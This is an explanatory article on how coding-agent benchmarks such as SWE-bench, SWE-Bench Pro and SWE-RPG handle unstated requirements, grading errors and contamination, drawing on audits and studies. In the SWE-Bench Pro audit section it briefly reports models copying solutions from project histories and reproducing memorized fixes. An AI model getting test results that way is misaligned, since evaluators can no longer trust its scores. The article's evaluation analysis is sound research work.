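# Measuring implicit user intent and multi-step judgement in coding assistants

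## What is being measured, and how coding assistants are normally tested

A coding assistant is a program that uses an AI language model to help people write software. The simplest kind, autocomplete, proposes the next few lines while a programmer types. A coding agent takes a request in ordinary language, reads and edits a project's files, runs commands and returns a finished change. Developers and researchers compare these tools mainly through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The usual rule is that the finished code must pass a set of automatic tests.

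People who give work to a programmer expect things they never wrote down. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026), a study of phone assistants rather than coding agents, gives the example of a user who wants old documents deleted to free up space but does not want to lose active projects or files that have no backup. An unstated expectation like this is an implicit requirement. A request is underspecified if it leaves out information needed to determine the right result. A tacit capability is an ability that shows in how well an agent handles these unstated matters. Three tacit capabilities matter most for code.

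### Three abilities in one request

Suppose a small company has a web page that lists its customer orders, and someone in accounts types to a coding agent: "Add a button that exports this table to CSV." (CSV is a plain text format for tables, which any spreadsheet program can open.)

*Inferring unstated goals* means working out what the user wants from the result but did not state in the request. The accountant has filtered the page to show last month's unpaid orders, so "this table" probably means those rows rather than every order the company has ever had. Customers' names should keep their accents when the file opens in a spreadsheet. If the page hides bank details from this employee, the file should leave them out too. A colleague could work out most of this by looking at the page, and would ask about the rest.

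*Anticipating later steps* means foreseeing what the code will have to handle later. The company has 300 orders now, but with 300,000, an export that assembles the whole file in the browser's memory may freeze the page. The next request will quite likely be for the same button on the invoices page. The agent should write a version that doesn't make such changes harder, but it needn't build them all now, since code for needs that never arise is also a burden.

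*Making sound architectural choices* means deciding where the new code belongs and which existing parts it should rely on. The project may already contain a function that fetches the filtered orders and checks who may see them. The agent can call that function or copy its logic into the code for the button. Both produce the same file at first. If a programmer later tightens the permission rule in the original function, the copy will still apply the old rule, and the export will leak data.

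The abilities overlap, but an agent can have one without the others. The permission check, for example, is part of the goal now and will affect the architecture later. An agent might understand what the accountant wants but implement it with copied code, or write tidy, extensible code that exports the wrong rows. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), an announcement from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, describes much the same weaknesses in current models: they struggle to infer intent, respect unstated constraints and foresee the long-term consequences of their changes. Cognition has some interest in finding these weaknesses because it has its own benchmark to promote, but it also has experience deploying an agent to customers.

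### How a change enters a software project

Programmers keep a project's files, and the history of every change to them, in a repository. The website GitHub hosts many public repositories. Anyone who finds a bug or wants a new feature can open a written ticket there, called an issue, which others can discuss. Someone then writes a change and submits it as a pull request. The maintainers, who decide what goes into the project, read the proposal, may ask for revisions, and either merge it or turn it down.

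Most established projects also contain tests, which are short programs that run some part of the code and compare the result with the expected one. A contributor who fixes a bug will often add a test that would have caught it. SWE-bench is built from these fixes and their tests, and most later benchmarks for coding agents build on SWE-bench.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python repositories. They kept the merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each human fix and discarded every candidate in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 items. The human fix serves as the reference solution for each item.

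### One SWE-bench item, from issue to score

One item comes from Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Its `subplots` function lays out a grid of charts, and the settings `sharex` and `sharey` control whether the charts share an axis.

The item begins with the issue text, in which a user reported that `sharey=1` produced an error, although `sharey=True` worked. Python programmers often write 1 and 0 for true and false, and the user expected Matplotlib to accept them. The report included the error message and a short piece of code that reproduced the error.

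The task also includes the code as it was before the fix. The relevant line, `if isinstance(sharex, bool):`, checks whether the setting is a true-or-false value and, if so, converts it to "all" or "none". The number 1 is an integer, so it isn't converted, and a later check that permits only four words rejects it. An agent receives only the old code and the issue. Brand and Denain (2025) say in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the human fix and the tests are hidden from the agent.

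The agent's answer is a patch, a file that specifies the lines to remove and add. Claude 2, a model from 2023, changed the line to `if isinstance(sharex, bool) or sharex == 1 or sharex == 0:` and did the same for `sharey`. For this run, the researchers gave the model the file that needed editing. Current agents search the repository for that file themselves.

To score a patch, a program restores the old code, installs the project, adds the hidden tests, applies the patch and runs the tests. For this item, one test had to go from failing to passing. That test draws a two-by-two grid for every pairing of eight settings, including 0 and 1, and checks which charts share an axis. Another 39 tests that already passed had to keep passing, to guard against a fix that breaks something else. An item counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes, and a missing test counts as a failure.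 The benchmark score is the percentage of items resolved. Claude 2's patch passed all 40 tests.

The human fix instead changed the condition to `if not isinstance(sharex, str):`, so that anything other than a word counts as true or false, and removed an old warning about integers. According to a comment beside it, the warning was to be removed once programmers could pass `sharex` only by name, and the function's opening line showed that this was already the case. Claude 2 left the warning and the comment in place. Jimenez and colleagues thought the human fix showed more attention to future problems. One can also argue for Claude 2's smaller edit, because the user had written that the warning was not part of the complaint, but both patches get the same mark.

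### From single functions to long tasks

The older benchmarks are outdated, but they explain why coding assistants are scored by tests. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Each problem asked for a single Python function, such as one that adds the odd numbers in the even positions of a list. Earlier work had often scored a program by how closely its text resembled a reference solution. Chen and colleagues objected that many different programs can do the same job, and that programmers judge code by whether it passes tests. Their model, Codex, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each. In 2023, SWE-bench asked models to resolve issues in whole repositories, which averaged 438,000 lines of code. The best model in the original experiments resolved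 1.96% of the issues. *The End of Code Review* (2026) reports that scores rose from there to over 70% by late 2025, though the later figures come from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 issues that human annotators had screened. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) argues that the leaderboard can no longer rank its top entries. OpenAI said in a February 2026 statement, cited in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), that the Verified subset no longer measures frontier coding ability.

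Current benchmarks use longer tasks, some of which can take an agent hours. Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, examined nine that appear in the evaluation reports for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. DeepSWE has 113 tasks written from scratch by people, with short descriptions and large code changes. FrontierSWE includes scientific computing and AI research. In Vibe Code Bench, the agent builds a whole web application from a description, and an automated browser then tests it by using it as a person would. Scoring has changed less than the tasks. Gorinova, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering*, observe that benchmarks related to SWE-bench differ in subject, length and how they check the work, but still pair the agent with a fixed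 environment and a fixed checker and report a single pass rate.

### What a pass rate is evidence for

Psychologists faced a similar difficulty with personality, which nobody can observe directly, so a questionnaire that claims to measure it needs further justification. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to language models in a review of 445 benchmarks by 29 experts. About 61% of the benchmarks aimed to measure a composite ability, one made up of several others, and only 53% came with any evidence of construct validity. The reviewers recommend scoring the components of a composite ability separately.

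Berndt and colleagues looked at nine coding benchmarks and found enough documentation to analyse eight. Only two of the eight stated explicitly what ability they were meant to measure, and seven reported a pass rate. The researchers argue that passing tests may be evidence that an agent can implement a given task, but does not establish that it can understand requirements, design an architecture or maintain a system. They present the study as preliminary. One author did the reading, with help from a language model, and the team did not audit any validation the benchmarks' creators had carried out. The study therefore identifies a risk to validity but does not show that any particular benchmark is invalid.

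A benchmark can only measure an ability that its tasks require, and SWE-bench Verified rarely requires any of the three. Its annotators removed items with unclear issue text, where an agent would have to work out what the user meant. According to Brand and Denain, an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the remaining fixes in under an hour, and only three of the 500 would take more than four hours, so there is little time for early decisions to cause problems later. An Amazon analysis that they cite classed 87% of the items as bug fixes and 4% as refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. Such work rarely involves architectural choices. Brand and Denain still regard a near-perfect score as strong evidence that a model can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects without help, though this ability, while useful, is much narrower than software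 engineering.

Longer tasks do not necessarily fill the gap. Cognition reproduces part of a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a current benchmark of command-line work. The agent must write a faster replacement for part of a Python library that analyses networks. The prompt specifies what to leave out, how to treat the values 1 and True, and a required speed of at least 5,000 times the original's. The task is very hard but leaves almost nothing to infer. Cognition picked the example to make its point, and there are exceptions. SWE-Atlas, another of the nine, includes underspecified tasks. Both SWE-Atlas and Cognition's FrontierCode grade some work against written criteria as well as tests.

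Even a benchmark that did exercise all three abilities could not separate them with one number. Write *g* for the chance that an agent infers the goal of a task correctly, *f* for the chance that it foresees what it needs to, and *a* for the chance that it chooses a sound design. If success requires all three, and they are independent of one another, then

pass rate = *g* × *f* × *a*.

A score of 48% fits an agent with *g* = 0.6, *f* = 0.8 and *a* = 1 and an agent with *g* = 1, *f* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.8 equally well. The first agent should ask its users more questions, while the second understands them perfectly but plans badly. Ordinary programming mistakes add a fourth unknown.

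Real tests are further from the ideal than this, because they tend to check only what the code does at the moment of testing. Suppose the hidden test for the export button filters a page of ten orders, clicks the button and compares the file with the expected one. An agent that exported every order would fail, but so would one that understood the request and got the date format wrong. The test would pass an agent whose export would freeze at 300,000 rows, or one that copied the permission check. The same thing happens in SWE-bench, where one task required Claude 2 to stop a routine in the machine-learning library scikit-learn from crashing on true-or-false data. It wrote a new conversion function, although an existing call could have done the conversion with one extra setting. The patch passed every test, but Jimenez and colleagues noted that it risked making the code less consistent.

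Breaking the failures down by test shows where a patch failed but not why. When given the right files to edit, Claude 2 produced 1,078 patches that could be applied to the code, and 110 of these resolved their issue. Another 471 fixed none of the target tests but broke nothing, and 436 fixed none and broke something that had worked before. A patch can break an old test because the model misread what the user wanted to keep, didn't foresee the effect on another part of the program, or made a typo. To tell these causes apart, an evaluator needs either tasks where only one of them is possible or someone to read the code.

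## Why hidden tests struggle with unstated requirements

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an agent building the export button will notice that the page hides bank details from this employee. The evaluator could write a hidden test that opens the exported file and fails if it contains an account number. But the request said only "Add a button that exports this table to CSV", so an agent that fails the test has arguably done what the user asked. Adding "leave out the bank details" to the request would make the test fair, but the test would then measure only whether the agent follows an instruction, not whether it would have thought of the bank details by itself.

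### A git clone that could write outside its folder

In *Maybe benchmarks should be broken?*, Jonathan Gabor describes running into this dilemma in a small experiment. Gabor asked GPT-5 mini, an older OpenAI model, to write a minimal clone of git, the program most developers use to record the history of a project's files. The clone passed a set of simple hidden tests, but Gabor read the code and found four problems. Two broke written instructions about how particular commands should behave, and new tests could fairly catch those. Gabor considered the third a defensible design choice. The fourth was that the clone would record and modify files outside its repository, which real git refuses to do.

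The instructions didn't mention files outside the repository, so Gabor, who also audits benchmarks, would have marked a test for this behaviour as too strict. Adding a sentence to the instructions would make the test fair, but a benchmark that spells out every constraint and edge case becomes a test of following instructions. Gabor then ran a newer model, GPT-5.2-codex, on the same task. It did better on average, but its clone still allowed the escape in 75% of runs, a rough figure because Gabor made only a few. The post recommends that benchmark authors leave out whatever would be obvious to a human developer and see which assumptions agents fail to make.

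People can disagree about which requirements are obvious. One reader replied that a reasonable developer might leave the check out of a first version, especially without knowing what the clone was for. The reader guessed that agents would do much better if told the code was for a real product. If that is right, the test partly measures how an agent interprets the word "minimal". An evaluator could find out by giving several developers the same request and counting how many add the check.

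### Writing the inference out of the task

Most benchmark makers have prioritized fairness. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench items for the Verified subset. They judged whether each issue was underspecified "and hence unfair to be testing on", and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. Three developers labelled each item, and a serious objection from any one of them removed it. They flagged 38.3% of the items for underspecified issues and 61.1% for unfair tests, and the screening removed 68.3% in all.

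Many of these items were rightly removed. In one, a user of scikit-learn reported that a function ignored its `copy` setting. To pass, an agent had to make the function show a deprecation warning in the exact words that the maintainers had chosen while discussing the pull request. The agent couldn't see that discussion or infer the wording from the user's goals. But a filter this severe will also remove issues that a good engineer could have worked out from the code, and OpenAI accepted that it was probably too strict.

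Newly written tasks follow the same norm. In *What Makes a Good Terminal Bench Task*, Bercovich recommends an unambiguous objective and says that a capable model's failure should teach the evaluator something about the model rather than show that the task was underspecified. The Terminal-Bench 4.0 prompt that Cognition reproduces, for a faster version of the NetworkX library, even describes the hidden tests. It gives the size and type of the graphs in the speed test and lists the cases on which the tests will compare the new code with the old, including empty graphs, isolated nodes and nodes linked to themselves. Programmers usually have to remember the empty graph without help, and often forget it. Cognition criticises the prompt but considers the benchmark a great way to isolate "pure model intelligence".

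*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to 1,865 tasks based on real changes, with reference solutions that average 107 lines across four files. It adds to each issue a list of requirements drawn from the tests and, where necessary, the names of the functions and classes that the tests call. One task is to make Open Library, a catalogue of books, look up missing details in Google Books. Nobody could guess some of its requirements, such as the function name `stage_from_google_books`. But a careful engineer would probably meet another one unasked, which is that the program must extend a record's existing list of sources rather than overwrite it.

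Deng and colleagues also ran two models without the added material. GPT-5's pass rate fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. The researchers blame the tests, which accept only a narrow set of solutions and so reject valid ones from an agent that hasn't seen the requirements. That must explain a good part of the drop, since an agent can't guess a function name. But the agents also failed to infer some missing information that they might have inferred, and the pass rate doesn't separate how much of GPT-5's 17.5-point drop came from each cause.

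### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

The 2024 screening did not remove every unfair test. By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks.

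In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the issue did not mention. For example, an issue in the code checker pylint asked for diagrams that show the types of a function's inputs. The human fix included a new function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by name. A solution that draws the diagrams correctly but has no function of that name fails before the first test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the issue did not describe. One pull request to the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three problems, but the task described only one. Models often fixed that one correctly and failed the tests for the other two. Another 5.1% of tasks had assorted other flaws.

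The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that o3 found hard. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500, and the other 362 may include more flawed ones. In 2025, Brand and Denain estimated that 5% to 10% of tasks were flawed, after inspecting 40 that the leading systems had all failed. Epoch AI, which published their estimate, now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that models had seen the tasks or their solutions during training. It had GPT-5 prompt three other models over 15 turns to elicit what they had memorized. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the issue and the human fix, including line numbers, when given only a task's identifier. GPT-5.2 reproduced another fix from a short snippet of the issue.

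Contamination makes it especially hard to measure whether a model can infer unstated requirements. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, require a setting called `edit_only` that the issue does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added such a setting around version 4.1. Judging by the score alone, the model would appear to have inferred what the maintainers wanted. The less a request says, the more an agent gains from remembering the answer, so benchmarks with public solutions are poorly suited to measuring inference.

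### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, examined these tasks in much the same way.

An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Investigator agents based on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then studied each flagged task several times. They could open the repository, run the tests and look at how models had failed. A researcher read their summaries, made the final decision and judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming a view from the task description, the tests and the reference solution before reading the filter's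 analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter did not flag, so both figures exclude any broken tasks it missed.

OpenAI sorts the flaws into four kinds:

- Overly strict tests enforce details of the implementation that the prompt doesn't specify.
- Underspecified prompts omit requirements that the tests enforce and that an agent could not reasonably infer.
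- Low-coverage tests check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass.
- Misleading prompts point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose prompt called for one space but whose hidden test required two. The engineers were better than the agents at spotting low test coverage, the flaw most likely to hide a missed implicit requirement. They picked it as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, against 4.1% for the agents.

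These figures are hard to reconcile with a top score of 80.3%. The engineers counted about 25% of the benchmark as broken in ways that should make tasks harder, even excluding the low-coverage tasks, which are easy to pass. An agent that failed all of those harder tasks could not have scored above 75%, so models must have passed some of them through lucky guesses, good inference or access to the answer. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its index in June because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

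OpenAI withdrew its recommendation without naming a replacement, and called for purpose-built benchmarks written by experienced developers. It argued that tests from a pull request exist to check one particular change, often after long discussion between contributors, and do not define what every acceptable solution must do.

### Ambiguity that the code can resolve

OpenAI did not count every unstated requirement as a flaw. It gave its investigator agents access to the repository so that they could distinguish true underspecification from reasonable ambiguity, which an agent can often resolve by studying nearby code and the project's conventions. This suggests a way to resolve the dilemma. A hidden test for an unstated requirement is fair if the agent had the evidence to infer that requirement. In the export example, the project already contains a function that checks who may see which details,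 so a test for leaked bank details would be fair. A test of the date format would also be fair if every other export in the project uses the same format. If the project contains no other exports, the test should accept any sensible format.

The rule is harder to apply when the evidence is outside the code. Gabor's agents started without an existing project, so they had no conventions to study. They could know that the clone should stay inside its repository only from how real git behaves and from a general sense of what is dangerous. Some auditors would call that task underspecified, and others would say that any competent programmer knows the clone should stay there.

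Even with a full codebase, people disagree about whether a test for an unstated requirement is a defect or a fair measure of skill. Brand and Denain describe an issue that reports a failure with negative hours, while the hidden tests also cover negative minutes. They counted the item as flawed because they were being deliberately strict to find an upper limit. But few engineers would be impressed by a colleague who fixed the hours and left the minutes broken. Cognition, whose FrontierCode grades work against criteria from maintainers, treats this kind of omission as a lack of thoroughness. Its example is a prompt that reports a bug in one part of the code when a sibling part has the same bug.

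Auditors' judgements differ too. In OpenAI's review, the engineers and the agent pipeline overlapped on the type of flaw in 74% of cases. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, audits the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 with automatic checks and model graders. A longer version (2026) measures agreement between auditors with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two advanced coding agents reached 0.80 on the main type of defect in each task. Cheaper models reached only 0.60 on whether a task's instructions matched its tests, which is the judgement most relevant to unstated requirements.

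*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro, avoids such judgements by treating any test of behaviour that the instruction never states as a defect. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing flagged tasks and checking each repair by solving the task again blind. The team repaired or retired 480 of the 731 original tasks, leaving 642. The new version should produce fewer grading errors, but it probably also leaves agents with less to infer.

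### What grading errors do to a score

A false pass occurs when the tests accept a wrong solution, and a false fail when they reject a correct one. Let the true rate be the share of tasks that an agent really solves, the false-pass rate the share of its wrong solutions that pass, and the false-fail rate the share of its correct solutions that fail. Then

observed pass rate = true rate × (1 − false-fail rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-pass rate.

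With a false-pass rate of 30% and a false-fail rate of 5%, an agent that really solves 40% of the tasks scores 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 56%. One that really solves 50% scores 0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.30 = 62.5%. Both scores are too high, and the gap between the agents shrinks from 10 points to 6.5. The errors multiply any such gap by 1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate, which is 0.65 here. An evaluator would need about 2.4 times as many tasks to detect the difference with the same confidence.

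Real error rates are hard to determine. Datacurve, which makes the competing benchmark DeepSWE, reports 8% false positives and 25% false negatives for SWE-Bench Pro. If these rates are defined as they are here, the scores are too low, but the gap shrinks by almost the same amount.

| False-pass rate | False-fail rate | True 40% appears as | True 50% appears as | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
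| 0% | 0% | 40% | 50% | 10 |
| 30% | 5% | 56% | 62.5% | 6.5 |
| 8% | 25% | 34.8% | 41.5% | 6.7 |

In a study in which maintainers reviewed agents' patches, METR (2026) assumed that SWE-bench Verified has no false fails, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit.

False passes are common on the same benchmark. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write subtly wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and then to write new tests that caught them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of the 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents. The formula uses the share of wrong solutions that passed, which is higher than this share of passes that were wrong. The leading agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%. If the new tests are right and the old ones never rejected a correct patch, 37.8% of its patches were wrong, and 16.6% were wrong but had passed the old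 tests, so its false-pass rate was 16.6/37.8, or 44%.

Those assumptions matter because a test made stricter to catch wrong patches can also reject correct ones. One task was to change how Django supplies a database password to another program. The new test uses a non-text password, such as a number, and 25 patches that had passed before fail it. One might hope an agent would foresee a numeric password, but an auditor could equally object that the issue never mentioned one. Yu and colleagues did try to prevent unfair rejections by having a model find and loosen any test that depended on details of the reference solution.

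### One attempt and one accepted answer

The usual scoring rule requires every test to succeed, so an agent that meets nine requirements and misses the tenth gets the same zero as an agent that does nothing. According to *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, the UK AI Security Institute's description of the benchmark, an agent also gets only one attempt at each task, which makes the measurement noisy. With 89 tasks, the standard error of a score can be as high as 5.3 points, nearly as large as the shrunken gap in the example above. Repeated runs reduce this noise, but they don't correct a test that rejects good work every time.

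Real users rarely stop at one attempt. The accountant would open the exported file, notice that a column was missing and say so. An agent that guesses wrong but makes its guess easy to see and change may be more useful than one that guesses right slightly more often. A test that scores only the first submission can't reward this, and it can't reward a good question either, because nobody is there to answer it.

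Hidden tests also tend to accept only one reading of a request. Deng and colleagues concede that a task may have several correct solutions that fail the original tests, and would prefer a grader that could recognise any of them. If a task is fully specified, its author can at least use the prompt to rule out other readings. When a requirement is implicit, several readings may be reasonable, and the reference solution reflects only the one the original developer happened to choose.

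### What tests are still good for

Defenders of hidden tests can fairly reply that every method has errors, and that the errors of hidden tests are manageable. A computer can run the same tests on thousands of patches, and anyone can reproduce the results. Evaluators can also correct a test later without running the agents again. Terminal-Bench now numbers its versions so that users can tell whether a change requires new runs or only regrading old ones. Loosening an overly strict test, for example, requires only regrading.

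Flawed tests can still put agents in roughly the right order. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. In one, the instructions called for a PostgreSQL query, but the tests were written for another dialect, Spark SQL (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Fixing the 28 tasks raised scores by up to 12 points, but the order of the 19 agents barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958 between the old and new results (1 means an identical order). This can happen under the formula because, if every agent has the same two error rates and these add up to less than 100%, the errors shift the scores and squeeze them together without changing their order.

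The ranking is less reliable among agents with similar scores. *UTBoost* (2025), an earlier attempt to add tests to SWE-bench Verified, changed 11 of 45 places on the leaderboard. With the tests that Yu and colleagues added, the leading agent fell to fifth, and the second-place agent, which had trailed it by 1.4 points, rose to first. By the same calculation as before, the new leader's false-pass rate was about 35%, compared with 44% for the former leader.

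Hidden tests should be expected to misjudge some agents more often than others when the agents differ in their ability to meet unstated requirements. Suppose two agents each satisfy the written request in 60% of tasks. In those tasks, one agent always meets the unstated requirements too, while the other meets them only half the time. Their true success rates are 60% and 30%. If the hidden tests cover only what the request states, both agents score 60%, and adding more tasks of the same kind will not separate them.

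## Checking whether agents recover requirements nobody wrote down

To tell those two agents apart, an evaluator has to know what each request left out. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) identifies these omissions for 163 real changes to 31 Python and Java projects. The agent gets the original issue and the repository and works without asking questions. Hidden tests then score its patch. For each task, the researchers also have a list of unstated requirements and a plan for the change, which a model grader compares with the record of what the agent did.

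### A whitespace bug in OpenRefine

One task comes from OpenRefine, a program for cleaning messy tables. It can import CSV files and tab-separated (TSV) files. The `trimStrings` setting controls whether the import strips spaces from the start and end of each value. According to the issue, the TSV import stripped them even when the setting was off.

The function that imports TSV files also handles other separators, so an agent could easily change more than it should. SWE-RPG records the missing requirement as a question and an answer. The question is whether the fix should change whitespace handling for every import of this kind, and the answer is that it should do so only for TSV and leave CSV imports as they were. The plan is to find the TSV branch of the function and switch off the parsing library's automatic trimming there. The accepted fix does this in two lines, one for leading spaces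 and one for trailing spaces.

An agent could discover the limit by reading the CSV code or trying a CSV import. It can't extend every fix to sibling code by default, even though Cognition counts a missed sibling as a lack of thoroughness. It has to check whether the sibling has the bug to determine the right scope.

### From interviews to reference answers

Zhou and colleagues interviewed ten experienced engineers at large technology companies to decide what to look for. They asked what developers need to know before they start, what missing information they have to recover, and which omissions most often lead to wrong implementations. They derived six categories from the answers. The examples in this table apply the categories to the export button from earlier.

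| Category | Example for the export button | Average per task |
|---|---|---|
| Functional intent | Does the file contain the filtered rows or all of them? | 1.21 |
| Business semantics | Does a part-paid order count as unpaid? | 0.60 |
| Technical context | Which browsers must the export work in? | 0.72 |
| Interfaces and protocols | Which text encoding does the accounting software expect? | 0.99 |
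| Code structure and naming | Where does the project keep its export code? | 0.47 |
| Data-structure semantics | Does an empty due date mean no deadline or missing data? | 0.54 |

Agents based on GPT-5.4 then wrote the questions and answers, about 4.5 per task. They read the issue, the repository and the accepted change, and looked for information needed for the implementation but not fully stated in the issue. Another agent checked that each answer was consistent with the repository, the developers' patch and the plan, and that it didn't give away implementation details. Two of the researchers reviewed every answer.

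Each step of a plan gives a goal, the relevant files, the intended changes and the constraints to respect. As a more practical check, a coding agent tried to carry out each step, and an evaluator judged whether the result was equivalent to the matching part of the human patch. If it wasn't, another agent revised the step. A plan that passes contains enough information to reproduce the accepted change, but a good engineer might have planned the work differently, so the grader accepts different files, designs and orders of work if they achieve the same thing.

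### Where the failed runs went wrong

Zhou and colleagues tested three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode) with six models each and ran every combination twice on every task, for a total of 5,868 runs. On average, the agents resolved 31.5% of the tasks. OpenCode with Kimi K3 did best at 49.7%, and Codex with MiniMax-M3 did worst at 17.8%.

For each failed run, GPT-5.6 Sol read a shortened record of the agent's work alongside the references. It assigned the failure to the earliest stage where the agent went wrong: understanding the requirements, planning, writing the code, or something else, such as a timeout. Requirement failures made up 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs, depending on the combination of agent and model, and were the largest group for most combinations. Coding failures made up 7.4% to 37.4% and planning failures 5.5% to 17.8%. Requirement and planning failures together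 made up 46.7% of all runs, or about two thirds of the failures.

Agents with similar pass rates can receive different diagnoses. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the model, Codex resolved 40.5% of the tasks and Claude Code 39.3%. The grader attributed failure to requirements in 40.5% of Claude Code's runs and to coding in only 7.4%. For Codex, the shares were 26.4% and 23.9%. If the diagnosis is right, a developer improving Claude Code should work on how it gathers context, while one improving Codex should also work on how it writes and checks code. It is a little surprising that the model's understanding of the requests would differ this much between the two agents, since both used the same model on the same tasks.

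### Doubts about the references and the diagnosis

The reference answers come partly from the accepted change, which the agent never sees. The validation showed that each answer fits what the developers did, but not that someone with only the issue and the old code could have reached it. The OpenRefine answer seems fair by this standard. Answers about structure and naming are riskier, because a name may be one of several reasonable choices, like the `get_annotation` function in OpenAI's audit. Claude Code covered 54.2% of the points on code structure, its lowest score in any category, and Codex covered 42.0%. The agents may be ignoring conventions, or the code may have contained no evidence for the answers. Engineers who had seen only the issue and the repository could settle this by answering the same questions, but Zhou and colleagues do not report such a trial.

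The attribution rule also favours requirement failures. If an agent misunderstands a requirement and later makes an unrelated coding error, the run counts only as a requirement failure. With 4.5 points to find per task and many of them missed, the grader may be able to find a missed requirement in almost any run. Comparing how many points successful and failed runs missed would help show whether the omissions caused the failures, but the published coverage rates don't separate the two groups. The grader's labels matched the consensus of human reviewers in 46 of 50 cases, so it probably applies the rule much as people would, but this agreement doesn't show whether the rule identifies causes.

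The records also seem to omit some of what the agents worked out. The grader credited OpenCode with identifying only 43.8% of the locations in the reference plans, compared with 79.7% for Claude Code, yet OpenCode resolved slightly more tasks (33.0% against 32.8%). An agent usually can't fix a bug without finding the right location, so OpenCode probably identified more of them than its record showed.

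A controlled experiment can avoid these problems by giving agents the same task with and without a piece of information. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon et al., 2026) did this with 381 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. It sorted the sentences of each issue by the kind of information they contained and built new requests from selected kinds. Real users mostly state only the problem, perhaps with a few extra details. Cutting the requests down to this and rewriting them in a casual style lowered the pass rates of seven models by 6.4 points on average. For bug fixes, including the desired behaviour raised the pass rate by about 8 points, while steps to reproduce the bug and details of the user's system made no measurable difference. For new features, including the motivation behind the request raised it by up to 7 points.

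These effects are smaller than the shares in SWE-RPG, but the two studies measure different gaps. SWE-RPG covers information that even the full issue left out, while Kim and colleagues removed information that somebody had written down. Their experiment can't separate poor inference from a lack of evidence, since some deleted sentences may be impossible to reconstruct. Its tasks are also public, so contamination could hide part of the effect.

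*ICAE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on building whole projects, also varies how much of the requirements they see on the same tasks. It argues that when an agent is given only a vague request, its failure could come from missing requirements or weak implementation, and the result doesn't show which. The same approach would test the SWE-RPG diagnosis directly if the failing agents were given the reference answers and run again. If the diagnosis is right, many of the runs blamed on requirements should now succeed, and few of those blamed on coding should.

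### Writing the unstated requirement first

An evaluator can also start with the unstated requirement and build a task around it, instead of working back from an accepted change. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter did this in *Implicit Intelligence*, which tests general assistants on 205 scenarios set on a simulated iPhone. A text file for each scenario describes the apps, their settings, the actions they allow and the conditions for passing. Claude Opus 4.5 simulates the phone. The agent sees the user's request and the available actions, but has to query the apps to learn their current state and can't ask the user anything. GPT-5.2 then checks the agent's actions and the phone's final state against the conditions.

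The scenarios fall into four categories:

- *Implicit reasoning* (70 scenarios) tests whether the agent infers a goal from context. Someone who turns on Do Not Disturb for a medical appointment may still want calls from emergency contacts.
- *Catastrophic risk* (56) tests whether it avoids irreversible harm, such as deleting the only copy of a file.
- *Privacy and security* (46) covers boundaries that users take for granted. An email thread forwarded to a new vendor should not include internal comments about pricing.
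- *Accessibility* (33) tests whether it adapts to the user's needs. Setting up a video call for someone with poor eyesight may also mean enlarging the text.

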